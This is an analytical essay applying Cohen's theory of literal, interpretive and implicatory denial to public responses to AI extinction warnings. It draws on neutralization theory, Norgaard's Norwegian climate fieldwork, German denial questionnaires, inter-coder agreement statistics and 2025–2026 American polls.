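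## Implicatory denial: accepting the danger and rejecting what follows

Someone can agree that AI might kill everyone, agree that this would be as bad as it sounds, and carry on exactly as before. The only question left is what that person ought to do. Cohen admitted that the term "implicatory denial" was broad enough to cover very different states of mind. Some people don't care, while others care intensely but stay silent, and an observer may be unable to tell them apart.

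The words people use vary just as much. The bluntest replies are "Not my problem" and "So what?", which give no reason. Cohen noticed that listeners find such replies hard to believe and look for an explanation, such as that the speaker hasn't understood or doesn't mean it. Other replies offer a short excuse containing a claim that could be true, such as "What can an ordinary person do?" or "Someone else will deal with it."

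The most elaborate replies are stories that reconcile what people know with what they do and with their good opinion of themselves. An engineer might say that he joined an AI company because careful people ought to be there, that he gives part of his salary to safety research, and that he will resign if things get worse. All of this may be sincere and sensible. An excuse has to be believable to work, so the best excuses closely resemble good reasons. One way to test the engineer's story is to ask him what would count as "worse".

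### Five ways to excuse oneself

In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), the American sociologists Sykes and Matza classified excuses of this kind, decades before Cohen's book. They asked why young delinquents break laws they believe in. Many delinquents feel guilt or shame when caught, admire honest people and refuse to steal from friends, so Sykes and Matza doubted the view, held by many scholars, that delinquents had a moral code opposed to everyone else's.

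Sykes and Matza start their explanation from the fact that most moral rules have exceptions. Killing is wrong, but soldiers may kill an enemy in combat, and the criminal law accepts pleas such as self-defence and insanity. Delinquents stretch these exceptions further than the law or other people would, which lets them break a rule without rejecting it. Sykes and Matza described five ways of doing this and gave each a slogan. The AI examples in the table are invented.

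| Technique | Slogan | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I didn't mean it." | "The race leaves us no choice." |
| Denial of injury | "I didn't really hurt anybody." | "One more model won't do any harm." |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming to them." | "People wrecked the planet, so they deserve to be replaced." |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Everybody's picking on me." | "Our critics use our chatbot every day." |
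| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I didn't do it for myself." | "My country has to get there first." |

People can also deny the victim less openly, when the victim is absent, unknown or a vague abstraction. "Eight billion people" is a very abstract victim, even though it includes the developer's own children.

Some techniques are interpretive or literal denial rather than implicatory denial. A boy who calls stealing a car "borrowing" is renaming the act, which is interpretive denial. "One more model won't do any harm" is a factual claim, so it is literal denial, and it may be correct.

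The theory also applies only to people who accept a rule and break it. It therefore fits people who help create a danger better than it fits bystanders, and it doesn't fit a developer who sincerely believes that building powerful AI is right. Sykes and Matza were interested in what excuses do for the people who use them, and set aside whether the excuses are valid. They noticed that delinquents who blamed bad neighbourhoods sounded much like sociologists. Similarly, "the race leaves us no choice" could be both a convenient excuse and a fair description of the market.

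Sykes and Matza's boldest claim was that people often have an excuse ready before they act, and that having it makes the act possible. If so, answering the excuse early could change what someone does, whereas answering an excuse invented afterwards might only make the person feel worse. To test this, researchers would have to record what people say before they act. Sykes and Matza conceded that the research was scattered and that these excuses often fail to protect delinquents from guilt.

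### A warm winter in Bygdaby

The American sociologist Kari Norgaard used Cohen's idea in *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006) to explain why people who worried about climate change did so little about it. Starting in June 2000, she spent about a year doing fieldwork in a rural community of about 14,000 people in western Norway, to which she gave the pseudonym Bygdaby. She attended meetings, listened to what people talked about, followed the news and interviewed 21 women and 25 men for one to two hours each.

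She chose the 46 people for their variety and local knowledge. They included farmers, students and retired shopkeepers, and their politics ranged from the Communist Party to the Christian People's Party. Because the sample was not random, it can show how people in Bygdaby thought but not how common each view was. Many did not bring up climate change, so she asked what they thought of the recent weather. Then she asked whether they believed the climate was changing, whether they discussed it with friends and what responsibility Norwegians had.

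Norwegians' inaction on climate change could not be explained by a lack of information, money or interest in politics, as an American's might be. Norwegians were well educated and politically active, only the Japanese read as many newspapers, and the country had grown rich by selling oil and gas. Norgaard told the climate researcher Mike Hulme, in *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'* (2026), that if any nation could respond to climate change, one might expect it to be Norway.

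The weather made climate change a hard subject to avoid. October was 4°C warmer than average and November 5°C warmer, and the snow arrived about two months late. The ski resort opened on 26 December with a single run of artificial snow, which staff had spent 14 days making around the clock. The ice on the lake was too thin for fishing, and a woman who walked on it fell through and drowned. From November to January, Norgaard counted 34 stories about climate change in Norway's three largest newspapers. She acknowledged that one strange winter might not be evidence of climate change, but residents often connected the two.

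She met one person who said he was not concerned and a couple who raised doubts, but nobody who thought the issue was insignificant. Eirik, who worked for the county, linked the milder winters to greenhouse gases and to drought and famine in Africa. Lars, a local politician, thought it was too difficult to know whether pollution was to blame but said people shouldn't take the chance.

Yet residents did not write letters to the editor, press politicians to act or cut down on fossil fuels, according to Norgaard's *Living in Denial* (2011). Local political, volunteer and even environmental groups did not discuss climate change at the strategy meetings she attended.

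People told her that thinking about climate change was unpleasant. Vigdis, a student, was often afraid, and the more she thought about the melting ice and the floods to come, the more afraid she was. Others felt helpless because the problem was so large and governments could not agree on what to do. Eirik felt guilty about driving and flying, but he wanted his wife and children to enjoy the same things as their friends. One resident, holding both hands in front of their eyes, said that people wanted "to protect themselves a bit."

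### How a community keeps a subject out of daily life

Residents remarked on how odd the weather was, shook their heads, perhaps said *klimaendring* (climate change), and changed the subject. Local custom favoured staying cool, optimistic and in control, so fear and guilt were awkward to express. It also directed attention to the past and to nearby events. Monuments to local history stood all over the town centre, and residents joked about having eyes in the backs of their heads. Norgaard found it more normal there to think about life 200 years earlier than 20 years ahead.

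When the conversation turned to blame, people usually said that Norway was a little country, that it had been poor until recently, and that the Americans were far worse. Newspapers reported that the United States produced 25 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases with 4 per cent of its people. The comparison was fair for totals, but the gap per person was much smaller. The government added that Norwegian gas was cleaner than coal, so selling more of it would help the climate. Critics answered that the new gas-fired power plants would still raise Norway's own emissions, which the country had promised to limit.

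Norgaard calls these stories interpretive denial because they present the facts more favorably. By Cohen's definitions, "Norway is a little country" is closer to implicatory denial, since the speaker accepts that the warming is real and serious and disputes only how much Norway is obliged to do about it. The argument about gas rests partly on a prediction about what other countries would burn instead, and that prediction could be right.

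These habits led Norgaard from individual denial to what she calls socially organized denial. *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing* starts with the psychological side. Robert Lifton, who studied survivors of Hiroshima, wrote that everyone in the nuclear age knows they could die at any moment but carries on as though the threat did not exist. Norgaard saw a similar "double reality" in Bygdaby, where a teacher named Kjersti told her, "We live in one way, and we think in another."

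Lifton's account can be read as describing what happens inside each person's head. Norgaard added an idea from the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argued that people learn from those around them what to notice and what to ignore, much as they learn manners. Suppose a man is uneasy about the missing snow. He knows that his neighbours don't dwell on frightening subjects, so he makes a brief remark and asks about the football. His neighbour is uneasy too, but hears only the brief remark and assumes the man isn't much bothered. Both now have a little more reason to keep quiet next time, though nobody has told them to and neither has repressed anything.

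Norgaard thinks this silence also served Norway's economic interests. Oil and gas production had tripled in ten years, while the share of Norwegians who were "very much worried" about global warming fell from 40 per cent in 1989 to less than 10 per cent in 2001. The two trends fit her account, but worry can fade for many reasons, and Norway could have profited from the silence without the profit being its cause.

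Her evidence that people knew about climate change but seldom discussed it is strong. Her evidence that the silence caused the inaction is weaker, because she studied one community in depth and did not compare it with a similar town where people talked freely.

### Other reasons for doing nothing

Norgaard herself wrote that nobody could prove that denial was the reason people in Bygdaby failed to respond. At least three other explanations are worth considering, and they apply equally to people who accept an AI warning and do nothing.

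People who feel helpless may be right. In 2001 Norway emitted about 42 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, well under 1 per cent of the world total, and Bygdaby had only a tiny share of that. If every resident had stopped driving, the effect on the climate would have been too small to measure. This is a good defence of their driving, but a weaker defence of their failure to write to politicians. Norway was a major oil exporter with a voice in climate negotiations, so its policies mattered more than its residents' driving.

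*Implicatory denial* (Norgaard, 2017) describes a feeling that since nobody else is acting, "why should I?" This can be an excuse, but it can also describe a real difficulty, because many contributions achieve little unless other people contribute too. To tell which it is, we can ask what the person would do if others acted. Someone who would join a campaign of a million people but can't see how to start one is waiting for others to act, while someone who would stay at home either way has some other reason for not acting.

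People also have other priorities. Vigdis worked against racism, and Norgaard was struck by how politically active people in Bygdaby were on behalf of the wider world. Nobody can work on every serious problem, so a poll finding that people believe in a danger but rank it low does not by itself show that they are avoiding it.

People who agree about a danger can disagree about what would reduce it. Coxon and Amodei largely agreed about AI but disagreed about a temporary ban. An observer who looked only for support for a ban would wrongly conclude that Amodei wanted nothing done.

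### The 38 witnesses

The murder of Kitty Genovese shows how badly observers can go wrong when they infer indifference from inaction. Winston Moseley attacked and killed her near her home in New York early on 13 March 1964. In his opening chapter, Cohen repeats the usual account, in which at least 38 neighbours saw her or heard the struggle over forty minutes and none intervened or phoned the police. That account came from a newspaper article published two weeks after the murder, and it inspired hundreds of studies of passive bystanders.

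In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) checked the story against the trial records and later research by a local historian. Nobody has produced a list of the 38. Five neighbours testified about that night, and three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing the stabbing. One saw two people standing close together, thought nothing of it and went back to bed.

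Another shouted from his window and scared Moseley away. Genovese got up and walked slowly around the corner, out of the witnesses' sight. Moseley found her again in a stairwell, where only one of the known witnesses could have seen the attack. Several residents later said that they or their relatives had called the police. Manning and colleagues caution that such late recollections can't settle who called and when. But at least one neighbour, Sophie Farrar, reportedly phoned the police and then ran to Genovese's side.

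In 2016 the *New York Times*, which had published the original article, admitted that it had "grossly exaggerated" the number of witnesses and what they had perceived. It said that many neighbours thought they had heard lovers or drunks quarrelling, and that two people did call the police (quoted in Poynter, 2016).

The correction does not clear every witness. Charles Skoller, an assistant district attorney at the time, believed that many people had heard the screams, and he described the conduct of two witnesses as horrible. The correction also doesn't change the finding, repeated across experiments, that people are more likely to help when they are alone than when others are present.

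But the original story is a poor example of implicatory denial. A neighbour who mistook the attack for a quarrel did not know what was happening, so he could not have rejected what followed from it. The man who shouted had acted, and had some reason to think it had worked. People who reasoned backwards from the death ignored what each neighbour knew, could have done and did. Norgaard avoided part of this mistake by asking residents what they knew. Anyone who wonders why the public ignored an AI warning should also start by asking what people knew, because many may never have heard the warning, or may have taken it for publicity.

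### Students who applied anyway

A recent survey shows how researchers code excuses and how much the coding depends on their judgement. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about looking for work. It concerned the ethics of technology companies, not AI catastrophe, and covered military work, exploitative working conditions, environmental damage, invasion of privacy and harm to mental health.

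The students listed the companies they had applied to and ranked what mattered to them in a job. Of the six considerations on the researchers' list, pay came first and ethics last. If a student had applied to a company linked to something they had expressed concern about, the researchers pointed out the conflict in the survey and asked for the student's thoughts. Of these students, 55 per cent said they had become less likely to apply to that company.

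Two of the researchers sorted the written answers into categories they developed as they read. The most common category, covering 18 per cent of respondents, was "moral disengagement", which means separating one's actions from one's moral standards to avoid guilt. People can do this by calling the action moral, playing down the harm or shifting responsibility to someone else. Other students said they badly needed a job, that the company would hire someone else or that no large company was blameless. Some held managers or legislators responsible, much as Sykes and Matza's delinquents blamed forces beyond their control.

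The 18 per cent is not a count of people in denial. The researchers give the example of a student who saw little danger in companies collecting data on millions of people and had nothing to hide. They attribute this answer to a lack of understanding of surveillance. If they are right, the student was mistaken about the harm, which is closer to literal denial than to ignoring a known duty. The researchers rightly put students who said that military work would be an honour in a separate group, because those students saw no conflict to explain away.

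The sample was also small and consisted of volunteers. Because the students explained themselves after they had applied, the survey cannot show whether their excuses came before the decision to apply, as Sykes and Matza's theory requires.

In a result relevant to Norgaard's idea, 22 per cent of final-year students and recent graduates felt strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1 per cent thought this was the usual view in their field. Students who believe they are alone in worrying may keep quiet, as the two men in the invented conversation about snow did. However, a view held by 22 per cent is not the usual one, so most of the students may have judged their field correctly. It would have been a better test to ask them what percentage of their peers were strongly concerned.

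### Telling denial from justified inaction

One of Cohen's conditions for judging inaction harshly was that acting carried no risk. Almost every useful action carries some risk or cost, so this condition would excuse nearly everyone. A fairer standard is whether the cost is tolerable. Once it is clear that someone understood and believed the warning, three questions help to separate denial from justified inaction:

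1. **Do they accept a duty to act?** Eirik did, since he said that he should do more. A student who thinks military work honourable does not, so a critic has to argue with the student's moral views. Developers who warn about AI and continue to build it have more to explain than their customers do, because they help to create the danger.
2. **Do they have the means?** The critic should name an action that this person could take and that has a reasonable chance of helping. "Do something about AI" does not count. An engineer who could report a failed safety test to a regulator has means that a shop worker lacks.
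3. **Could they bear the cost?** One student in the survey said he or she would take an internship from Satan to avoid homelessness. Someone with savings and several job offers can't give that reason. In Bygdaby, raising the subject at a meeting would have cost a resident little more than some embarrassment.

If the answer to all three questions is yes and the person still does nothing, implicatory denial is a reasonable description. If any answer is no, the person has a reason for not acting, though it may not last. A graduate who joins an AI company to pay the rent may have saved two years' salary by age thirty, and the answer to the third question may then be different.

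## Measuring the three forms separately

Cohen worked out the three forms of denial from examples. Researchers can test whether the forms are distinct by asking many people how much they agree with various statements. If the forms are distinct, people who agree with one statement of interpretive denial should tend to agree with the others, but their agreement with statements of implicatory denial should be less consistent. The most direct tests come from German surveys about climate change.

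### Turning denial into 26 statements

In *Avoidance, rationalization, and denial*, Wullenkord and Reese (2021) built a questionnaire called the Climate Self-Protection Scale. They started with 99 statements, some from earlier interviews and questionnaires and some they wrote themselves. They left out literal denial because it is fairly rare in Germany.

In their first study, 354 Germans rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Wullenkord and Reese discarded 18 ambiguous statements, then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. They dropped statements that fitted no group, fitted two groups or nearly duplicated another. This left 26 statements in five groups, or subscales. Wullenkord's dissertation, *Psychological Self-Protection in the Face of Climate Change* (2021), lists them all.

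| Subscale | Form | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of global severity | Interpretive | 3 | "I believe that climate change won't be as severe as expected in the future." |
| Denial of personal severity | Interpretive | 4 | "Climate change will not affect me here in Germany." |
| Rationalization | Implicatory | 7 | "My personal influence on climate change is negligible." |
| Avoidance | Implicatory | 8 | "I try not to think about climate change." |
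| Denial of guilt | Implicatory | 4 | "I have nothing to blame myself for when it comes to climate change." |

Wullenkord and Reese tested whether the pattern was an accident of the first set of answers by surveying another 453 Germans, who were about ten years older on average and included more men. The five subscales fitted the new answers reasonably well. They then tested a statistical model that grouped the subscales under Cohen's two forms. It fitted almost as well as a model that let all five subscales correlate with one another, and they accepted it partly because Cohen's theory supported it. The first study had shown only weak signs of the two forms.

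The correlations from the second study are less clear-cut. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The two interpretive subscales had a correlation of 0.58, so they belong together. The correlations among the three implicatory subscales were 0.39, 0.30 and −0.04, an average of 0.22. The average correlation between an implicatory subscale and an interpretive one was higher, at 0.37. The implicatory subscales therefore had less in common with one another than with the interpretive subscales, from which they were supposed to differ.

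The correlation of −0.04 is between avoidance and denial of guilt. People who feel guilty about the climate may avoid the subject because of that guilt, and so score high on avoidance and low on denial of guilt. The wording may also contribute. Agreement counts as denial for 24 of the 26 statements, but for the other two, both about guilt, disagreement does. Someone who tends to agree with everything therefore gets a high avoidance score but a lower score for denial of guilt.

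On most subscales, people with higher scores reported doing less for the environment (correlations between −0.24 and −0.31), but denial of guilt was unrelated to reported behaviour (−0.03). The volunteers could also enter a raffle and say how much of any prize they would give to an environmental organisation. People with higher overall denial were slightly less willing to donate in the first study (−0.19) but not in the second (−0.04).

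### Adding literal denial

In *From denial of facts to rationalization and avoidance*, Wullenkord (2022) added statements of literal denial and surveyed 1,007 Germans, with quotas for age and gender. The table shows how each subscale correlated with literal denial and with two possible predictors, right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for traditional values, obedience and harsh punishment) and need satisfaction (how far people feel they act freely, do things well and belong).

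| Subscale | Literal denial | Right-wing authoritarianism | Need satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal denial | – | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Denial of global severity | 0.83 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Denial of personal severity | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Rationalization | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Denial of guilt | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Avoidance | 0.37 | 0.27 | −0.19 |

The correlation of 0.83 between literal denial and denial of global severity is very high, and correcting for measurement error would raise it to about 0.90. Largely the same people said that the climate was not changing and that the change would not be so bad, so the two forms were barely distinguishable in this survey, while avoidance was much more distinct.

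Wullenkord also tested whether some people specialised in literal denial and others in avoidance, using latent profile analysis, which groups people by their pattern of scores. She tried between one and nine groups on half of the data, then repeated the analysis on the other half. The groups differed only in level, with some people scoring low on everything and others scoring higher on everything, so she found no separate group of "implicatory deniers".

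The predictors differed somewhat between forms. Wullenkord combined right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for social hierarchy and a belief that people should dominate nature into one measure of right-wing ideology. This measure was the strongest predictor of every form, especially literal and interpretive denial. But the correlations with authoritarianism alone range only from 0.27 to 0.38, so the difference between the forms is modest.

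Unmet psychological needs predicted some kinds of implicatory denial, but only weakly. The largest correlation was −0.19, for avoidance, so need satisfaction accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in avoidance. People with unmet needs avoided the subject and rationalized more, but denied guilt less. After controlling for the other predictors, men rationalized and denied guilt more, while women avoided the subject more. An average score for implicatory denial would hide these differences.

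The evidence is mixed on whether people deny climate change to defend themselves against a threat, as the name "self-protection" implies. In the same survey, people with more climate anxiety avoided the subject more, as the theory would predict. But in an experiment with 392 Germans, Wullenkord threatened some participants' self-esteem to see whether they would become more defensive, and their denial did not change. She measured denial with the questionnaire and with reaction-time tests meant to detect attitudes that people do not report.

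### Why the scores rise together

People who scored high on literal denial also tended to score high on all three implicatory subscales. This is inconsistent if they are denying the same claim in both ways, because implicatory denial accepts the facts that literal denial rejects.

The questionnaire produces part of this pattern. A man who believes that the climate is not changing will probably agree that he has nothing to blame himself for and that his own influence is negligible. Both answers follow from his belief about the facts, but they raise his score for implicatory denial. The procedure for sorting replies to AI warnings avoids this by coding only the first part of the warning that a speaker rejects. Survey researchers could do something similar by studying implicatory answers only among people who accept that climate change is real and serious. A tendency to agree with any statement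 would also raise most of the scores together.

Some of the overlap is probably real. A person who dislikes climate policy may welcome every argument against it, just as some commentators on the B'Tselem report questioned the evidence and then defended the methods. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations or show whether people move from one form to another as evidence accumulates.

The three forms can be positively correlated and still be distinct, as height and weight are. Better evidence that they differ would be that they have different causes or respond to different kinds of persuasion. For instance, if new temperature records reduced literal denial but left avoidance unchanged, researchers would have a good reason to measure the two separately.

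### What the statements take for granted

People can only report what they notice about themselves. One avoidance statement reads "I try to ignore climate change in everyday life to feel safe." Someone who has pushed the subject out of mind completely might honestly disagree and score low, so the subscale measures only avoidance that people recognise and admit. Wullenkord acknowledges that defensive processes are often unconscious and that people may give answers that make them look good.

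The scale also treats the threat as real, which is reasonable for climate change. Even so, agreeing that "My personal influence on climate change is negligible" raises a person's denial score, although the statement is true of nearly everyone. Wullenkord and Reese point out that some people may deny guilt because they already do all they can. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond a high score to show that a person's agreement with the statements is defensive.

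### Other ways to divide up climate scepticism

*The climate change skepticism questionnaire* (De Graaf, Stok and colleagues, 2023) uses 12 statements to measure doubts about trend, attribution, impact and response, and was not based on Cohen's forms. Three studies, with 534, 352 and 252 participants, supported these four dimensions, and participants gave similar answers when they retook the questionnaire. More sceptical people were less inclined to behave sustainably and more resistant to change in general, but no more prone to motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion they want). This result also does not support treating scepticism as a defence.

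Friedrich and Best developed a similar 12-item scale in *Measuring Climate Change Scepticism* and tested it on 532 Germans. Their attribution statements include "Claims that human activities are changing the climate are exaggerated." Wullenkord and Reese use an almost identical statement, that the human influence on climate change "is being overstated", but they classify it as denial of global severity, and therefore as interpretive denial. By Cohen's definitions it is closer to literal denial because it disputes a cause. This may help explain the correlation of 0.83.

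The number of dimensions also depends on the questionnaire. Larzabal-Fernandez, Castrechini and colleagues tested a 12-item climate scepticism questionnaire on 426 people in Spain and found a single dimension. Their questionnaire is easily confused with De Graaf and colleagues', which is also abbreviated CCS-Q. Hilbig (2024) complains in *Judgments and beliefs about climate change* that researchers in this field use a striking variety of scales, often without testing the structure they assume.

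### Denial in newspaper comments

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with questionnaires by studying what people write without being asked. For *The climate battles of ideas* (2024), Ramos and Castro collected readers' comments on climate articles in two Portuguese newspapers, the moderate *Diário de Notícias* and the right-leaning *Observador*, from January 2019 to June 2021. Of 1,629 comments, 451 disputed mainstream views on climate change. Ramos and Castro kept the 99 that were relevant to the article and had a clear, developed argument.

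They sorted these comments with an adapted version of Sykes and Matza's techniques of neutralization, adding a category for the claim that climate change is not happening.

| Main argument | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the accusers | 51 | 52% |
| People are not responsible | 21 | 21% |
| It is not happening | 14 | 14% |
| Other goals matter more | 10 | 10% |
| There are no victims, or they deserve it | 2 | 2% |
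| People are doing no significant harm | 1 | 1% |

One commenter wrote that the elite preached climate disaster while riding in private jets. Another accused "marxist-leninists" of exploiting young activists. Attacks on the accusers were the largest category in both newspapers. The 52 per cent applies only to well-argued sceptical comments, not to all sceptical comments or to Portuguese opinion. The 99 comments came from 83 accounts, so some people may have written more than one.

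Cohen's scheme has no separate form for attacks on the messenger, so the percentages depend heavily on how researchers classify them. The comments that deny the change, its human cause or any significant harm are literal denials, and they make up 36 per cent. If a researcher counts every attack on the messenger as an attempt to discredit the facts, literal denial rises to 88 per cent. If the researcher instead counts them all as ways of dismissing the messenger whatever the facts, implicatory denial rises from 10 to 62 per cent. Anyone who publishes percentages for Cohen's forms should therefore report these attacks separately.

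Ramos and Castro gave each comment a single code, even when it contained several arguments. Someone who mocked activists and then said that the climate had always changed would count only once, under whichever argument seemed dominant. Coding each argument separately would show which ones people tend to combine.

### Checking that coders agree

Ramos and Castro resolved their few disagreements by discussion. But one of them coded the comments and the other revised the codes, so readers cannot tell how often they would have agreed independently. Researchers usually check this by having two people code the same texts without seeing each other's answers, then calculating Cohen's kappa (named after Jacob Cohen, not Stanley Cohen), which measures how far their agreement exceeds chance.

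Suppose two coders sort 100 posts about AI. Each labels 60 as literal denial and 10 each as interpretive denial, implicatory denial, no denial and unclear. They agree on 80 posts, which sounds good, but they would often agree even if they handed out those labels at random. The chance that both would call a post literal is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. For each of the other four labels it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.40, and

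κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.67.

The coders achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. But coders can have a respectable overall kappa and still agree poorly on a rare label. These two might each call 10 posts interpretive but agree on only 3. For that label alone, observed agreement would be 0.86, because they would also agree that 83 posts were not interpretive. Chance agreement would be 0.82, so kappa would be only 0.22. Researchers who want to compare the three forms should publish a kappa for each one.

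A high kappa shows that coders applied a rule consistently, but the rule may be bad. Two coders who had agreed to label every attack on AI companies' motives as literal denial could reach a kappa of 1 and still misclassify many posts.

### What exists for AI

No published scale appears to measure the three forms of denial for AI catastrophe arguments. The closest attempt is the exploratory study *Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (2026), in which Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson interviewed 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. Participants rated eight statements about AI from 1 to 10, then rated them again after reading an invented story about an AI failure and once more after seeing a related newspaper headline. The stories were about a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of personal data and a blackout, not human extinction.

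Average agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33 after the story and was 3.67 after the headline. Support for stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42, then stayed at about that level. With so few participants and no comparison group, nobody can tell how much of these changes came from the stories rather than from answering the same questions repeatedly.

The eight statements came from an adapted scale of general attitudes to AI. One of them, "I do not think AI poses any real threat to humanity", resembles literal denial, but others are about jobs, privacy and personal well-being. None is about what people who accept a risk think they should do about it.

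The interviews were more informative. Meier and colleagues had expected people to deny the risks, but participants were partly aware of them and resigned. They worried about privacy, manipulation and jobs but felt unable to change anything. One asked, "Why expend the effort?" This resembles implicatory denial, although participants may have been right that they had little influence.

### What an AI scale would need

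Researchers could not adapt the German questionnaire just by replacing "climate change" with "AI". A climate scale can treat some answers as mistaken because the science is settled, but an AI catastrophe is a disputed forecast. Someone who says "the damage won't be as severe as people claim" may turn out to be right, so an AI scale should record that answer as a position rather than a sign of denial. The invented statements below show how many other things agreement with an item could mean.

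| Statement | Possible form | Another reason to agree |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will never be powerful enough to kill everyone." | Literal | The person has good grounds for the forecast. |
| "The 2026 break-ins were ordinary security failures." | Interpretive | The person has read the reports and thinks this explains them best. |
| "I change the subject when people talk about AI killing everyone." | Implicatory | The person thinks the idea is silly. |
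| "It isn't my job to do anything about the risk from AI." | Implicatory | The person has no useful way to help. |

The last two statements can count as implicatory denial only if the person believes that the risk is serious. Researchers should therefore first ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is, by what date, and whether they consider that chance serious. Researchers would then look for implicatory denial only among those who do. This requires a large sample. If a quarter of participants considered the risk serious, researchers would need to survey 2,000 people to study 500. To avoid counting justified inaction as denial, researchers should also ask those 500 what they think they could do and what they would have to give up to do it.

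Statements about current AI capabilities need a separate section because their answers can be checked. Those answers can change within months, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores did, so researchers would have to date the statements and replace them regularly. Otherwise they would be measuring who had read the latest news.

Agreement should count towards denial for about half of the statements and against it for the rest, so that a habit of agreeing does not raise every score. Some statements, such as "AI is certain to kill everyone within five years," should also measure excessive alarm, because a scale that can identify only people who worry too little could not test the rival diagnosis of panic.

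Researchers would then have to confirm the structure with new participants and compare it with simpler models, including one in which a single general attitude to AI explains all the answers. They should also check the scale against behaviour, for instance by offering participants a short summary of recent safety tests and recording who declines to read it. In a stronger test, they would give a random half of the participants good new evidence of danger and then question everyone again. If the forms are distinct and the evidence is persuasive, literal denial should fall in that half. Some people who changed their minds might then start giving reasons for not acting. A single survey cannot detect this shift from literal to implicatory denial.

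## Which forms appear in public opinion

Until researchers build a denial scale for AI, evidence about the public has to come from ordinary opinion polls. Most polls cover one part of an AI warning, such as whether people expect a catastrophe or how important they think AI is. One answer rarely shows which form of denial, if any, a person is using, but answers from the same person about two parts give a better indication.

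### One American voter in four

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

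Of every 27 voters who expected extinction, then, 25 did not make AI a priority, which is about 93 per cent, or between 89 and 96 per cent allowing for rounding. The other 2, about 7 per cent, ranked AI highly, compared with about 4 in 73, or 5 per cent, of voters who did not expect extinction. Both percentages are rough, but they are close enough to suggest that expecting extinction made little difference to whether someone called AI a top issue. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly did not expect extinction, so they must have had another reason, such as concern about jobs.

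At most 25 per cent of American voters expect extinction and are in implicatory denial about it, and the true share could be far lower. The title of Jain's article comes close to putting the whole 25 per cent in denial with the words "don't care", but the poll did not measure how much anyone cared. Some of the 25 per cent may have been thinking of a date centuries away, in which case they could sensibly put healthcare first. Respondents could name only two issues, so a woman with a sick child and no insurance may have had AI in third place. Others may see nothing that they or any candidate could do. Some probably answered "likely" to a question they had never considered, so they hardly hold the belief whose implications they would be denying.

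The other 73 per cent are not necessarily literal deniers either. Even Hubinger, with his estimate of more than 10 per cent, could truthfully have said that extinction was not likely. So could someone who expects AI to take permanent control but leave people alive. Some of the 73 per cent may also be implicatory deniers, because a person can put the risk at 10 per cent, agree that this is serious and still shrug it off.

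Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, explain the low ranking by saying that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If this explanation is right, AI could become a priority very quickly after a visible disaster. The explanation does not assume that anyone is avoiding the subject, though it does not rule that out.

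### How the wording moves people between forms

In other polls, 41 to 73 per cent of Americans were worried or pessimistic. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes two of these polls, one by YouGov for Yahoo News and one by Public First for Politico. YouGov also ran its own survey in early 2026. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings.

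| Poll of Americans | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | How likely AI is to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI will "someday" destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
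| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

A woman who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone in her lifetime, and who worries about it, would tell The Argument and Yahoo that extinction is unlikely. She might tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and she would tell YouGov and Quinnipiac that she is concerned. Anyone who sorted people by these answers would call her a literal denier in two polls and a believer in the other three, although her view was the same in all five.

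A man who is sure that AI will replace humanity in a thousand years, and does not mind, would answer "likely" in the first two polls and "almost certain" in Politico's, because "someday" includes the year 3000. But he would tell YouGov and Quinnipiac that he was not concerned. He would look like a believer when asked about likelihood and a denier when asked about concern, the opposite of the woman.

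Estimates of literal denial therefore vary widely. The figure is 73 per cent if everyone in The Argument's poll who did not call extinction likely counts as a literal denier, but 25 per cent if only the people who told Quinnipiac they were unconcerned count. Politico's poll alone produces a similar range. Seventeen per cent called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, so a journalist could report that 17, 37 or 63 per cent of Americans accept the danger.

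A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* noted that asking people whether they are "concerned" is ambiguous. Respondents may take the question to mean how worried they are, given how probable they think the outcome is, or how bad the outcome would be. Nearly everyone thinks extinction would be bad, so the second reading makes it easy to agree. Quinnipiac's wording makes agreement easier still, because respondents only have to worry that AI "could potentially" threaten survival.

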